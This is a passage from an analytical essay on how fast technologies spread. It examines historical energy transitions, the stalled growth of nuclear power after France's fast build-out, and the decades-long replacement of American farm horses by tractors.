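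Part of the delay, though, comes from adding countries' figures together. Fossil fuels overtook wood in France in 1875, in the United States in 1885, in Japan in 1901, in the Soviet Union in 1930, in China in 1965 and in India in the late 1970s. If two countries of equal size each take 30 years to raise a new fuel's share from 10% to 90%, but one makes the switch 50 years after the other, their combined share takes 69 years to rise by the same amount.

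In Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions*, the energy writer Chris Goodall argues against Smil that world totals understate how fast a single country can change. Oil rose from 11% to 45% of British energy between 1950 and 1970, while the world took about 60 years to go from 5% to 40%. On logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, the turnover time is about 46 years for Britain and 104 for the world. Gas in Britain went from 1% in 1969 to 18% ten years later. Goodall is right, but Britain in 1950 could buy cars, tankers and refineries that other countries had spent decades improving, so its speed is not a good guide to how quickly the first country to use oil could have switched.

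### Light, heat and power in Britain

Fouquet, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, followed British energy by sector and service (heating, power, transport and lighting) as well as by fuel. His *The slow search for solutions* (2010), which covers 1500 to 1920, found that the whole chain of innovation took more than 100 years on average and the diffusion phase nearly 50. According to BC3's *World Economic History Congress* (2009), which summarises an earlier version of that study, technical or institutional problems delayed some changes by decades or even centuries. Fouquet's *Historical energy transitions* (2016) put the fastest change in any one sector at thirty years. Changes across every sector and service took much longer.

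The main driver in his account is the price of the service, which is roughly

price of service = price of energy / efficiency

where efficiency is the amount of service that a unit of energy provides. Lighting is the clearest case. Fouquet (2015), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, estimates that in 1830 enough gaslight to match a 100-watt bulb burning for 30 days cost £2,700 in the money of 2000. By 1920 it cost £40. Gas lamps had become nearly seven times as efficient in the meantime, so the gas itself must have become about ten times cheaper, falling from about 35p per kilowatt-hour to 3.5p.

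Households then switched from gas to electric lighting while electricity still cost more than gas per unit of energy. At the start of the twentieth century, an electric lamp gave six times as much light per unit of energy as a gas lamp, so electric light became cheaper once electricity cost less than six times as much as gas. By the middle of the century, electricity had most of the lighting market. On average, households paid more per unit of energy but less per unit of light, so anyone comparing only fuel prices would have expected them to keep their gas lamps.

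A better service can also find buyers before it is cheaper. Steam power initially cost much more than water power, but manufacturers who needed power away from rivers bought steam engines anyway, which gave engineers a reason to keep improving them. In Pearson's figures, steam did not match water as a source of British power until about 1830, some sixty years after Watt's patent and more than a century after Newcomen's first engine. Fouquet adds that the declining industry can delay a change further by resisting it.

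Under this mechanism, the speed of a change depends on how much cheaper or better the new service is and how quickly its price falls, so later changes aren't necessarily faster than earlier ones. Britain may also have been slow because it was often the pioneer. Grubler and colleagues report that electric lamps took over 80% of lighting in the United States, measured by light output, within 25 years, while earlier British changes to whale-oil lamps and gaslight took between 75 and 126 years.

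### Sovacool's ten fast transitions

Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, collected cases that seemed to contradict the record of slow transitions. By his count, each took between 1 and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of its market, and together they affected nearly a billion people.

| Place | What changed | Years from 1% to 25% | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
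| Sweden | Efficient office lighting | 7 | 2.3 |
| China | Improved cooking stoves | 8 | 592 |
| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 3 | 216 |
| Brazil | Flex-fuel cars | 1 | 2 |
| United States | Air conditioning | 16 | 52.8 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 | 11.5 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 | 72.8 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 3 | 5.1 |
| Ontario | Closing coal power stations | 11 (from 25% to zero) | 13 |

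More than four-fifths of those people live in China or Indonesia and got a new stove. These were still large achievements. Indonesia's government gave households a free stove and gas cylinder and cut the subsidy on kerosene. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43 million in three years, with no need to wait for old power stations to wear out.

The Danish case is weaker evidence of a fast transition. Sovacool cites the switch in power stations from 90% oil to 95% coal between 1976 and 1981, but that was only a change of fuel. Combined heat and power, in which a station also heats nearby buildings, was supplying 61% of Danish electricity by 2010, more than thirty years after the policy began.

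Grubler and colleagues objected first to the finishing line of 25%, and doubled Sovacool's times to match histories that measure up to 50%. They left out Kuwait as too small and Brazil because he had counted new sales. That turned a range of 3 to 16 years into one of 6 to 32, which is too large a correction for counts that start at 1%. On a logistic curve, the time from a starting share to 25% or 50% is proportional to:

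| Starting share | Up to 25% | Up to 50% | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ln 9 − ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | × 2 |
| 1% | ln 99 − ln 3 ≈ 3.50 | ln 99 ≈ 4.60 | × 1.31 |

With the smaller factor, Sovacool's times become about 4 to 21 years.

Later data allow a rough check on two of the cases. Gas reached half of Dutch energy by 1971, twelve years after the discovery of the Groningen field. Sovacool gives ten years for it to reach a quarter. Air conditioning was in 49% of American single-family homes by 1973, 26 years after cheap window units went on sale. Sovacool's figure is 16 years. The longer periods are 1.2 and 1.6 times his, both below 2, although the American figures compare slightly different sets of homes.

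Even the doubled times are much shorter than the 47 to 69 years that twentieth-century transitions took in western European economies. The choice of when to count a transition as complete therefore cannot explain the gap, and the reply depends on its other argument, that Sovacool's cases are a different kind of change.

### Locomotives, railways and whole transport systems

Grubler and colleagues think that transitions take longer when more things have to change together. They illustrate this with transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, using the turnover time for each kind of change:

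| Change | United States (years) | Soviet Union (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Improving existing track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 and 44 (two waves) |
| Building all transport infrastructure | 80 | 80 |

A new locomotive could use the existing track, stations and timetable, whereas a new railway network needed land, bridges, crews and customers. The similarity between a market economy and a planned one suggests that the engineering mattered more than the politics, though the match is weaker than it looks because the Americans were improving their track with chemically treated sleepers while the Soviets were electrifying theirs. The figure of 80 years for all infrastructure also comes from adding together waterways, railways, roads and airways, which expanded at different times. The total takes longer to grow than its parts even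 if no part slows down, just as the two imaginary countries together took longer than either one.

The ranking helps explain Sovacool's cases. Most of them put a new device into an existing system, such as a stove in a kitchen or an efficient lighting unit in an office ceiling. Goodall uses the same reasoning to argue that solar power can spread quickly, because it feeds into an existing grid. Smil answers that wind and sunshine are intermittent, so relying on them requires cheap storage or long new transmission lines, and the grid of the 2010s had too little of either.

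Grubler and colleagues also point out that most of the fast cases leave out the formative phase, which averaged 22 years across the 16 technologies Bento and Wilson studied. The phase was relatively short for catalytic cracking (a method of refining oil), nuclear power and jet aircraft, but all three emerged around the Second World War, when governments paid for development, shared patents and cared little about price. This is some evidence that urgent demand can shorten the phase.

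Late adopters skip much of this work because they buy proven designs. In 13 energy technologies, growth took longest in the pioneering countries, less time in the countries that followed, and least in the latecomers. But latecomers often settle at a lower level of use. Japan's main period of car buying began in the 1950s and lasted a few decades, yet by the 1990s Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the 1930s. A quick national transition is therefore weak evidence of how fast a technology will spread when it is new everywhere.

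Rapid early growth is not a much better guide. Kramer and Haigh, whose work Grubler and colleagues cite, found that new energy technologies grow by about 26% a year for two decades, which multiplies them a hundredfold. Their growth slows once they supply around 1% of the world's energy. Goodall calculated that solar power would go from 0.3% to half of world energy in about 16 years if it kept growing at 40% a year, but if it followed Kramer and Haigh's pattern, its growth would slow long before then.

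Factors other than complexity also make some changes slow. In two classic studies covering 34 industrial innovations, turnover times ranged from 2 years, for canned beer in American breweries, to 52 years, for a technology in British textile mills. The cost of the new equipment, its expected profit and the industry explained most of the differences, which fits Fouquet's account of lighting. In one of the studies, an innovation that cost twice as much had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

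Published cases are also skewed toward successes, because researchers rarely write up transitions that failed. India ran many programmes to change its cooking fuels, but by 2016 none had produced change nearly as rapid as that in China and Indonesia. World totals include such failures, which is one reason they show slower change than the published cases do.

Sovacool concluded that both sides were partly right and that much of the disagreement came from where people start counting. By Smil's measure, American oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the market, but its share also rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925. These two accounts differ by at least fifteen years on when oil got close to a quarter, which Sovacool does not discuss. His conclusion about measurement seems fair, but his ten cases don't contradict the main finding, because none of them is a large economy changing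 most of its equipment for the first time.

### Did the old sources go away?

Smil and most other energy historians describe a series of transitions in which new fuels take over from old ones. Fressoz, in *More and More and More*, argues that the main sources have accumulated instead. People burn about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago, and 95% of all the coal ever mined was mined after 1900. The Energy Institute's magazine New Energy World reports that coal and oil use both set records in 2023.

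Fressoz, a historian of science, thinks this happened because energy sources depend on each other. In CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he explains that British coal mines in the early twentieth century used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels. A century earlier, the whole country had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Oil made coal cheaper to dig and move, and cars needed steel, which took coal to make. Use of a fuel could grow even after a better technology replaced it in its main role. Electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, but in the 2000s car headlights alone used much more oil than the whole world did in 1900, when oil was mainly used for lighting.

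He attributes the usual story partly to the use of percentages. In an interview for il manifesto's *The myth of the energy transition*, he says that people began to describe energy history in shares only in the 1970s. Cesare Marchetti's model of competing fuels also used shares. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) reports that the model fitted more than a century of data but no longer does.

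Fressoz is right about the totals, and they are a useful corrective, but some of his comparisons are less convincing. Britain's coal mines did depend on wooden pit props, but the country was mining over 200 million tonnes of coal a year, and the props would have supplied less than 1% as much energy if burned. He also writes that coal use grew by 300% between 1980 and 2010. World coal output roughly doubled in those years, which is a large increase but well short of 300%.

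Population growth accounts for much of the growth in firewood use. There are about four times as many people as a century ago, so if the world burns three times as much wood, the average person burns a quarter less. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* makes a related argument using shares of total energy. Biomass supplied just over half of the world's energy in 1900, while traditional biomass now supplies about 5%, mostly in poor countries. Its share has been below 1% in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan for decades, and in India it fell from 42% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. On this view, the total amount of wood burned worldwide is rising because some countries have not yet switched to other fuels.

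Coal is harder to judge because rich countries have moved some of their coal use abroad. Fressoz cites estimates that Britain consumes between 50 and 90 million tonnes a year once the coal used to make its imports is included, against 9 million tonnes burned at home. Even the higher estimate is less than half of what Britain burned each year in the mid-1950s, so British coal use has fallen, but by less than it appears when only coal burned at home is counted.

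The newest sources are still small. Fossil fuels supply more than 80% of the world's energy, according to CNRS News in 2025. The Breakthrough Institute puts coal at roughly 25% and wind and solar together at about 6%, but it also says wind and solar supply barely half as much as traditional biomass, which it puts at 5%. Its essay probably mixes two ways of counting. A coal-fired power station loses about 60% of its fuel's energy as waste heat, so many statisticians multiply wind and solar electricity by about 2.5 to show how much fuel it replaces. This adjustment can more than double the apparent progress of the present transition. Without it, the 6% for wind and solar becomes about 2.5%, which is half of the 5% for traditional biomass.

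Other critics accept the history but question what follows from it. Adam Tooze, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, regrets that it ends in the early 1990s, before the growth of green technology and the rise of China. Age of Transformation's *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"* argues that earlier energy sources accumulated because each made the others easier to extract, and that renewables will not work that way. This may prove correct, but it is a prediction that cannot be tested against records of coal and wood. Fressoz himself says that the absence of a past transition does not make a future one impossible.

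Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) criticises the book for having little theory. Fouquet's work on prices supplies some. In Britain in the 1870s and 1880s, a 10% fall in the price of transport or lighting led people to use about 15% more of it, so more efficient engines and lamps increased the amount of fuel burned. Over generations, such responses and rising incomes greatly increased consumption. British lighting use grew 295,000-fold between 1700 and 2010, according to Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*. A 10% price cut now raises use by only 1% to 5%. If poorer countries follow the same path, new energy sources should be more likely to displace old ones as people get richer, but Fouquet is unsure that these countries will follow it closely.

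The effect on the climate depends on the total amount of fuel burned, and by that measure the world has yet to complete a transition away from any major fuel. Technological change can be much faster, because a machine can go out of use while people burn its fuel for other purposes. Fressoz accepts that diesel engines replaced steam engines. American railways had replaced half of their steam traction by 1950, with a turnover time of 12 years, but American coal production did not peak until 2008.

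## Nuclear power: a fast start and a stalled spread

Nuclear fission went from the laboratory to the power station unusually fast. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. In June 1954 a small Soviet reactor at Obninsk became the first to supply a power grid, fifteen and a half years after the discovery. Yet nuclear power has never supplied as much as a fifth of the world's electricity, and its share is now about half what it was in the mid-1990s.

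### Wartime money

Fission's early phase was short largely because of the war, as Grubler and colleagues argue. A new technology normally depends on the few customers who will pay for an expensive and unreliable early version. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had one customer with almost no budget limit. It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 money, according to estimates in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, and most of that went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. The army paid for both materials at once, before it knew which would work better.

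Military money also helped the first power stations. The pressurised water reactor, now the most common type, came out of the American navy's submarine programme. In France the early work was mainly military, and the first civilian reactors were a by-product of it. Utilities therefore got a working technology without paying for much of its development, but nobody had yet shown that it could compete with coal.

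Once power companies were the main buyers, growth was fast but not exceptional. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, counted 2 power reactors in 1955 and 66 in 1965, and expected more than 200 by the end of 1975. By their figures, capacity grew 29% a year in the second decade, only slightly faster than the 26% that Kramer and Haigh found typical of new energy technologies.

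### The jump in explosive power

The nuclear bomb was a discontinuity in explosive power. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, estimated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the 1945 jump in explosives represented. It fitted an exponential trend to earlier explosives, starting with gunpowder, and found that the trend would have taken about 7,000 more years to match the Nagasaki bomb. A linear trend, or one that left out gunpowder, would still have taken over 3,000 years. The exact number means little because it comes from extending a nearly flat trend so far, but the jump is enormous by any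 of these methods.

The fast start had a physical cause. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission splits the nucleus, which holds millions of times more energy, and engineers had no series of intermediate materials to work through. A fission bomb also needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, so nobody could start with a tiny one. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that this made heavy spending worthwhile straight away, and that if a range of weaker versions had been available, buyers might have worked up to the large ones gradually. Grace notes that writers on AI who use the nuclear analogy are often referring instead to the sudden change in a single pile of uranium from almost inert to extremely reactive. That threshold inside one device has no bearing on how fast a technology improves over the years.

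There was no comparable jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 money, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the whole Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough and makes the bomb look somewhat too expensive, because the price of TNT leaves out the casing and neither figure includes delivery. With an atomic bomb, a single B-29 could deliver explosive power that would otherwise have taken more than 2,000 full bomb loads. American plans from 2013 imply a cost of about $400 a ton, so nuclear explosives eventually became much cheaper than TNT.

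### Why dense fuel did not make cheap power

Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 3 million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of coal. Ordinary reactors use less than 1% of the energy in mined uranium, so in practice the advantage is closer to 20,000 times. That is still a huge jump, but people buy electricity, and its cost per kilowatt-hour is roughly

c = K + M + p / (eη)

Here K is the cost of building the station, spread over all the electricity it will produce, and M is the cost of running it. The last term is the cost of fuel, where p is the price of a kilogram, e is the heat it contains in kilowatt-hours and η is the fraction of that heat the station turns into electricity. A rise in e reduces only the last term, so even a fuel with unlimited energy would leave K and M to pay. Nuclear stations also cost more to build than coal or oil stations.

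Uranium also costs far more per kilogram than coal or oil, and most reactors need it enriched and made into fuel rods. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1974 money, against 1.6 cents for oil, a much smaller difference than the tens of thousands of times more energy that uranium holds per kilogram. Fuel was also a limited part of the total cost. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) reports that it accounted for 431 billion of the 1,643 billion francs (in 1998 money) that France's civilian programme cost, so even free fuel would have saved only about a quarter.

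Nuclear power also offered customers no improvement in service, unlike gas and electric lighting. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal station, so the case for building reactors had to rest on lower cost or on a government's wish to import less oil.

### France's fifteen years

France had both reasons. After the oil crisis of 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced orders for 13 gigawatts (GW) of reactors within two years, when the country had only about 3 GW. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, then ordered five or six reactors a year. About 50 GW joined the grid between 1980 and 1990, and the finished programme's 58 reactors supplied nearly 80% of French electricity. Chatham House, a British think tank, estimates that the transition took around 15 years, compared with more than 200 for the switch from wood to coal in British homes.

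Grubler credits the French system of government for the speed of the country's nuclear construction. A small group of state engineers made the decisions, public opposition had almost no effect, and EDF ordered standard designs in bulk and managed construction itself. EDF's reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors.

The fifteen years exclude most of the formative phase, however, as Sovacool's other fast cases do. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimates that France spent more than 100 billion francs on civilian nuclear research in the 1960s but had only three commercial reactors by 1969. It then dropped its own design and licensed one from Westinghouse, an American manufacturer.

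Another reason the share reached 80% is that French planners overestimated demand. In 1973 they expected France to need 750 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2000, but it needed only 430. The 400 TWh that the reactors produced would have met little more than half of the expected demand. Orders continued at full speed after demand had slowed, which left France with too many reactors and EDF with heavy debts. The programme slowed abruptly after 1981.

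Costs rose throughout. France published no figures for individual reactors, so Grubler inferred them from annual spending and construction dates.

| Series | Reactors | Years of construction | Average time to build (months) | Cost per kilowatt (thousand 1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (900 MW) | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 (900 MW) | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 (900 MW) | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
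| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 (1,500 MW) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

On these averages, the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 between the first series and the last; Grubler's 2009 report puts the increase at more than threefold. Running costs stayed flat, so French nuclear electricity was reasonably cheap overall. But France could not keep building at its early speed. Construction of its next reactor, at Flamanville, began in 2007, and the reactor did not reach the grid until 2024.

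### The world share and the forecasts

Few other countries followed France that far. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and fell to 8.8% in 2025, its lowest in about 45 years, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, as summarised in taz's *Weltweite Stromherstellung*. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) gives the industry's own, similar figures of about 17% in the mid-1990s and 9% in 2025. It also reports that reactors produced a record 2,702 TWh in 2025. Nuclear power's share had halved because total electricity supply had grown faster than nuclear output.

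Almost all the recent growth has been in China. Between 2006 and 2025 China started up 53 reactors and closed none, while the rest of the world closed 55 more than it opened. Nuclear output outside China is about where it was thirty years ago. According to the Status Report, solar power overtook nuclear in 2025, with 2,783 TWh. The Korea Herald's *Solar growth in China, India powers clean energy surge by 2025* reports that the energy think tank Ember did not expect this until 2026.

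In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, forecast that world nuclear capacity in 2000 would most likely be ten times what it turned out to be.

| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | 2000 | 2,450–3,950 | About 350 |
| IAEA, 1974 | 2000 | 3,600, at most 5,300 | About 350 |
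| IAEA, 1980 | 2000 | 1,030–1,650 | About 350 |
| International Energy Agency, 2000 | 2020 | 323 | 415 |

In *Nuclear Power Development*, Krymm and Charpentier forecast in 1980 that reactors would supply 26–35% of the world's electricity in 2000, a forecast they called modest beside the earlier ones. The actual share was 16% in 1999, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *the future is changing*.

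Shorter-range forecasts were not much better. In 1974 the IAEA forecast 255 GW of world capacity for 1980, but the world had only 109 GW at the start of 1979. Forecasts of US capacity for 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest. Forecasters raised their estimates as orders came in, but many of those orders were later cancelled.

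By 2000 official forecasts were making the opposite mistake. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that the International Energy Agency, which had expected capacity to shrink, made a forecast for 2020 that was 22% too low, while the industry's forecast was within 1%. In both periods the official forecasts relied too heavily on the recent trend.

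### Why the spread stalled

Slower growth in demand explains a large part of the shortfall. The IAEA's forecast of 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity was about 40% of the world's expected generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of 9,000 GW. The actual total was about 3,500 GW. In 1978 the world had 1,830 GW of capacity, 109 of it nuclear, so under the forecast reactors would have made up about half of the capacity added from then on. Half of what the world actually added would have brought nuclear capacity to about 920 GW. On this rough calculation, which ignores the replacement of old stations, slower growth in demand accounts for the drop from 3,600 GW to 920, and other causes for the drop from 920 to the actual 350. The IAEA (1989) also reported that slow growth in electricity use had led utilities in industrial countries to cancel or delay plants.

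Accidents came too late to have started the decline. Utilities worldwide ordered 52 reactors in 1974 but only 9 in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Fukushima accident of 2011 caused a sharp fall in output, and political decisions have since closed working reactors in Germany and Belgium. The accidents probably made a recovery less likely.

Krymm and Charpentier blamed that collapse on political opposition and uncertainty, arguing that reactors were still cheaper than the alternatives. They worked for an agency set up partly to promote nuclear power, and their argument does not account for two economic problems. A utility with enough power stations has no reason to order another, however cheap. According to Grubler, American construction costs were also rising by 10–15% a year after inflation, and even at 10% they would double in about seven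 years.

Regulation was one reason for those increases. Statistical studies of American reactors found that new safety rules raised costs, as did larger and more complex designs that took longer to build. But France had stable regulation and its costs still more than doubled. Grubler thinks safety improvements contributed little to the rise, and blames larger reactors and the attempt to replace the Westinghouse design with a French one. But costs were already rising before those changes. CP2 reactors cost about a third more per kilowatt than the first series, although both were 900 MW and had almost the same design.

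Grubler calls this "negative learning", meaning that costs rise with experience. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes that this is inherent in nuclear power, since people in hardly any other field get worse at something by doing more of it. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and two colleagues compiled construction costs for seven countries and found that South Korea's had roughly halved since its first reactor. Grubler and two other critics replied that the figures left out interest during construction and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Other economists have found some learning in France too, as long as builders repeated the same reactor model.

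Construction times support the view that costs did not have to rise. A reactor that China connected in 2025 took 62 months to build, as fast as the first French series, while one in India took 163. China builds standard designs in series, as France did at first. These times suggest that delays come more from how a country organises the work than from anything inherent in fission, though a short construction time doesn't prove a low cost. There is strong evidence that costs rose in the United States and France, but much weaker evidence that they rise in general.

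Cheaper energy sources also held nuclear power back, particularly later. In 1974 forecasters thought oil could not fall below $6–9 a barrel in 1973 prices, but by 1998 it had fallen to about $3.50. When the IAEA lowered its nuclear projections in 2013, it cited cheap natural gas, the growth of renewables and Fukushima, according to POWER's *A Nuclear Status and Trend Overview*. Cheaper alternatives cannot explain the fall in orders after 1974, when oil was expensive, but they help explain why orders did not recover once the surplus of power stations had gone.

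Nuclear power shows that a quick invention doesn't always spread quickly, though one case can't show how often this happens. Fission reached a power grid less than sixteen years after its discovery, but 71 years after that it supplied 9% of the world's electricity. Its share in France had reached nearly 80% with much the same technology, so physics did not set that limit. Fission power was developed quickly because one government would pay almost anything for it, but its spread depended on hundreds of utilities. Most of them needed fewer new power stations than they had expected and had cheaper options than nuclear.

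## Animal power: how engines replaced horses

Petrol and diesel engines took over almost all of the horse's work, at least in rich countries, whereas nuclear power took only part of the market from coal and oil. The United States has the most useful record of this change, because officials there counted horses, mules, tractors and cars for decades. Some writers on AI now treat that record as a warning about what could happen to human workers.

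### Why railways needed more horses

Steam power did not reduce the number of American horses in the two centuries after Newcomen's engine. *Horses and Mules*, a table from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), lists 4.3 million horses and mules on farms in 1840, 8.3 million in 1870 and 21.5 million in 1900, decades in which railways spread across the country. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of American horses also grew per person, and that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

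Railways replaced some of the work horses did. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the new railway had reduced that to one. But trains only went from station to station, so most of the goods they carried needed a horse-drawn cart at each end of the journey. Cheap rail transport led people to send far more goods, and the extra short trips gave horses more work than they had lost on long-distance coaches.

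Canals are a less certain example. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so a canal would employ more horses than the road it replaced only if traffic along the route grew more than fiftyfold. Historians can't say whether traffic grew that much. The total number of horses held steady or rose anyway, perhaps because canals increased trade and goods still had to reach the water by cart.

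Horses kept their work after railways arrived because locomotives were no use in a field or at a shop door. The petrol engine was light enough to work in both places, so fewer tasks remained for horses.

### The American counts

The table combines USDA's yearly estimates with figures from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how tractors spread. Farm power here means the combined pulling power of tractors and work animals.

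| Year | Farm horses and mules (millions) | Farm tractors (millions) | Tractors' share of farm power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 | 0.001 | About zero |
| 1920 | 25.7 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.92 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 | Over 4.5 | 97% |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Towns and mines had another 3.45 million in 1910, which fell to 2.13 million by 1920. If that decline was steady, the national total peaked at about 29 million in 1915. By 1954 farms had more tractors (4.69 million) than horses and mules (about 4.1 million), according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

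After 1918 the number of horses and mules on farms fell at a roughly steady pace. Farms lost about 630,000 animals a year up to 1930, 460,000 a year in the 1930s and 670,000 a year in the 1940s. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives a total of 3.3 million for 1958, which implies a loss of 550,000 a year after 1950. Similar annual losses took a growing share of the remaining animals, so the percentage decline rose from just under 3% a year before 1940 to 10% a year in the 1950s. This makes the end of the decline look more sudden than the beginning.

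Tractors replaced animals and also greatly increased the total power available on farms. They supplied 65% of farm power in 1940, when animal power was only about a third lower than in 1920. Total farm power more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed roughly the same. But counts of animals understate how far the use of horses had declined by the mid-1950s. Csorba reports that in 1956 about two-thirds of the farms still using work animals used them for fewer than ten days a year.

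### Horses and cars in towns

The change was much faster in towns. Nakicenovic compared the number of cars with that of horses and mules kept off farms. Cars made up 1% of the combined total soon after 1900 and 50% in 1917. By 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million horses. On a logistic curve, rising from 50% to nearly 99% in 13 years implies a turnover time of about 13 years, close to the 12 years other writers often give. CleanTechnica's *The EV Transition Could Mirror The Horse To Model T Transition* (2017) quotes a similar range of 10 to 15 years from Fuad Hasanov, an economist at the International Monetary Fund.

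These figures are approximate, because Nakicenovic had to assume that each horse stood for one vehicle, and the early counts of horses were poor. Because the number of cars was growing, horses' share of the total also fell sooner than their number did. When cars reached half of the total in 1917, towns and mines probably still had about 2.5 million of the 3.45 million horses they had kept in 1910. By far the most sudden fall came later, when the number dropped by 82%, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

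Cars could spread quickly because they used existing roads, just as new locomotives used existing track. Only 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, and surfacing most of the rest took over 75 years. A motor vehicle also covered 35 miles or more in a day, compared with 10 to 20 for a horse-drawn one.

### Why tractors took decades

On farms, the tractor's share of power implies a turnover time of about 32 years, more than twice as long as in towns. Horses were harder to replace on farms, where they ploughed, planted, cultivated, mowed and hauled, than in towns, where they mostly pulled vehicles along roads.

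The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the Farmall of 1924 was the first that could work among growing row crops. Rubber tyres, introduced on new models in 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads. By the early 1940s most farms could do without horses altogether. Gross's *Scale versus Scope* finds that tractors were slow to reach corn farms because those farms had to wait for general-purpose models.

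Many farms kept both work animals and tractors for years. In 1940, 53% of American farms had animals but no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. The rest had neither, and many of them probably hired someone with a machine.

Horses also became cheaper to use as tractors replaced them. After allowing for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. The effect spread well beyond the farms that bought tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them out of the local market. Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheap horses were one reason the South adopted tractors late.

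Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, give more weight to wages. Horses took a lot of labour because they needed feeding and grooming every day of the year and worked more slowly than tractors. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, so farmers had little reason to save labour until the 1940s. Tractors also improved throughout this period. In the model, farmers choose the cheapest mix of inputs each year, which is enough to reproduce the slow spread of tractors. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall is much larger if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

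The two studies disagree about horse prices. Manuelli and Seshadri found that holding prices at their 1910 level made hardly any difference, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using it. This weakens Olmstead and Rhode's argument but doesn't refute it, since they also cite cheaper feed, which the test left out. The model's good fit is also less impressive than it seems, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its settings to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model, and after 1940 it predicts a steeper fall in horses than occurred.

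Both studies conclude that better tractors mattered a great deal. In Olmstead and Rhode's statistical analysis, larger farms explain about 8% of the spread of tractors, and cheaper machines and fuel relative to wages explain another 22%. They attribute most of the rest to improvements in design and the spread of information, although they measured neither directly.

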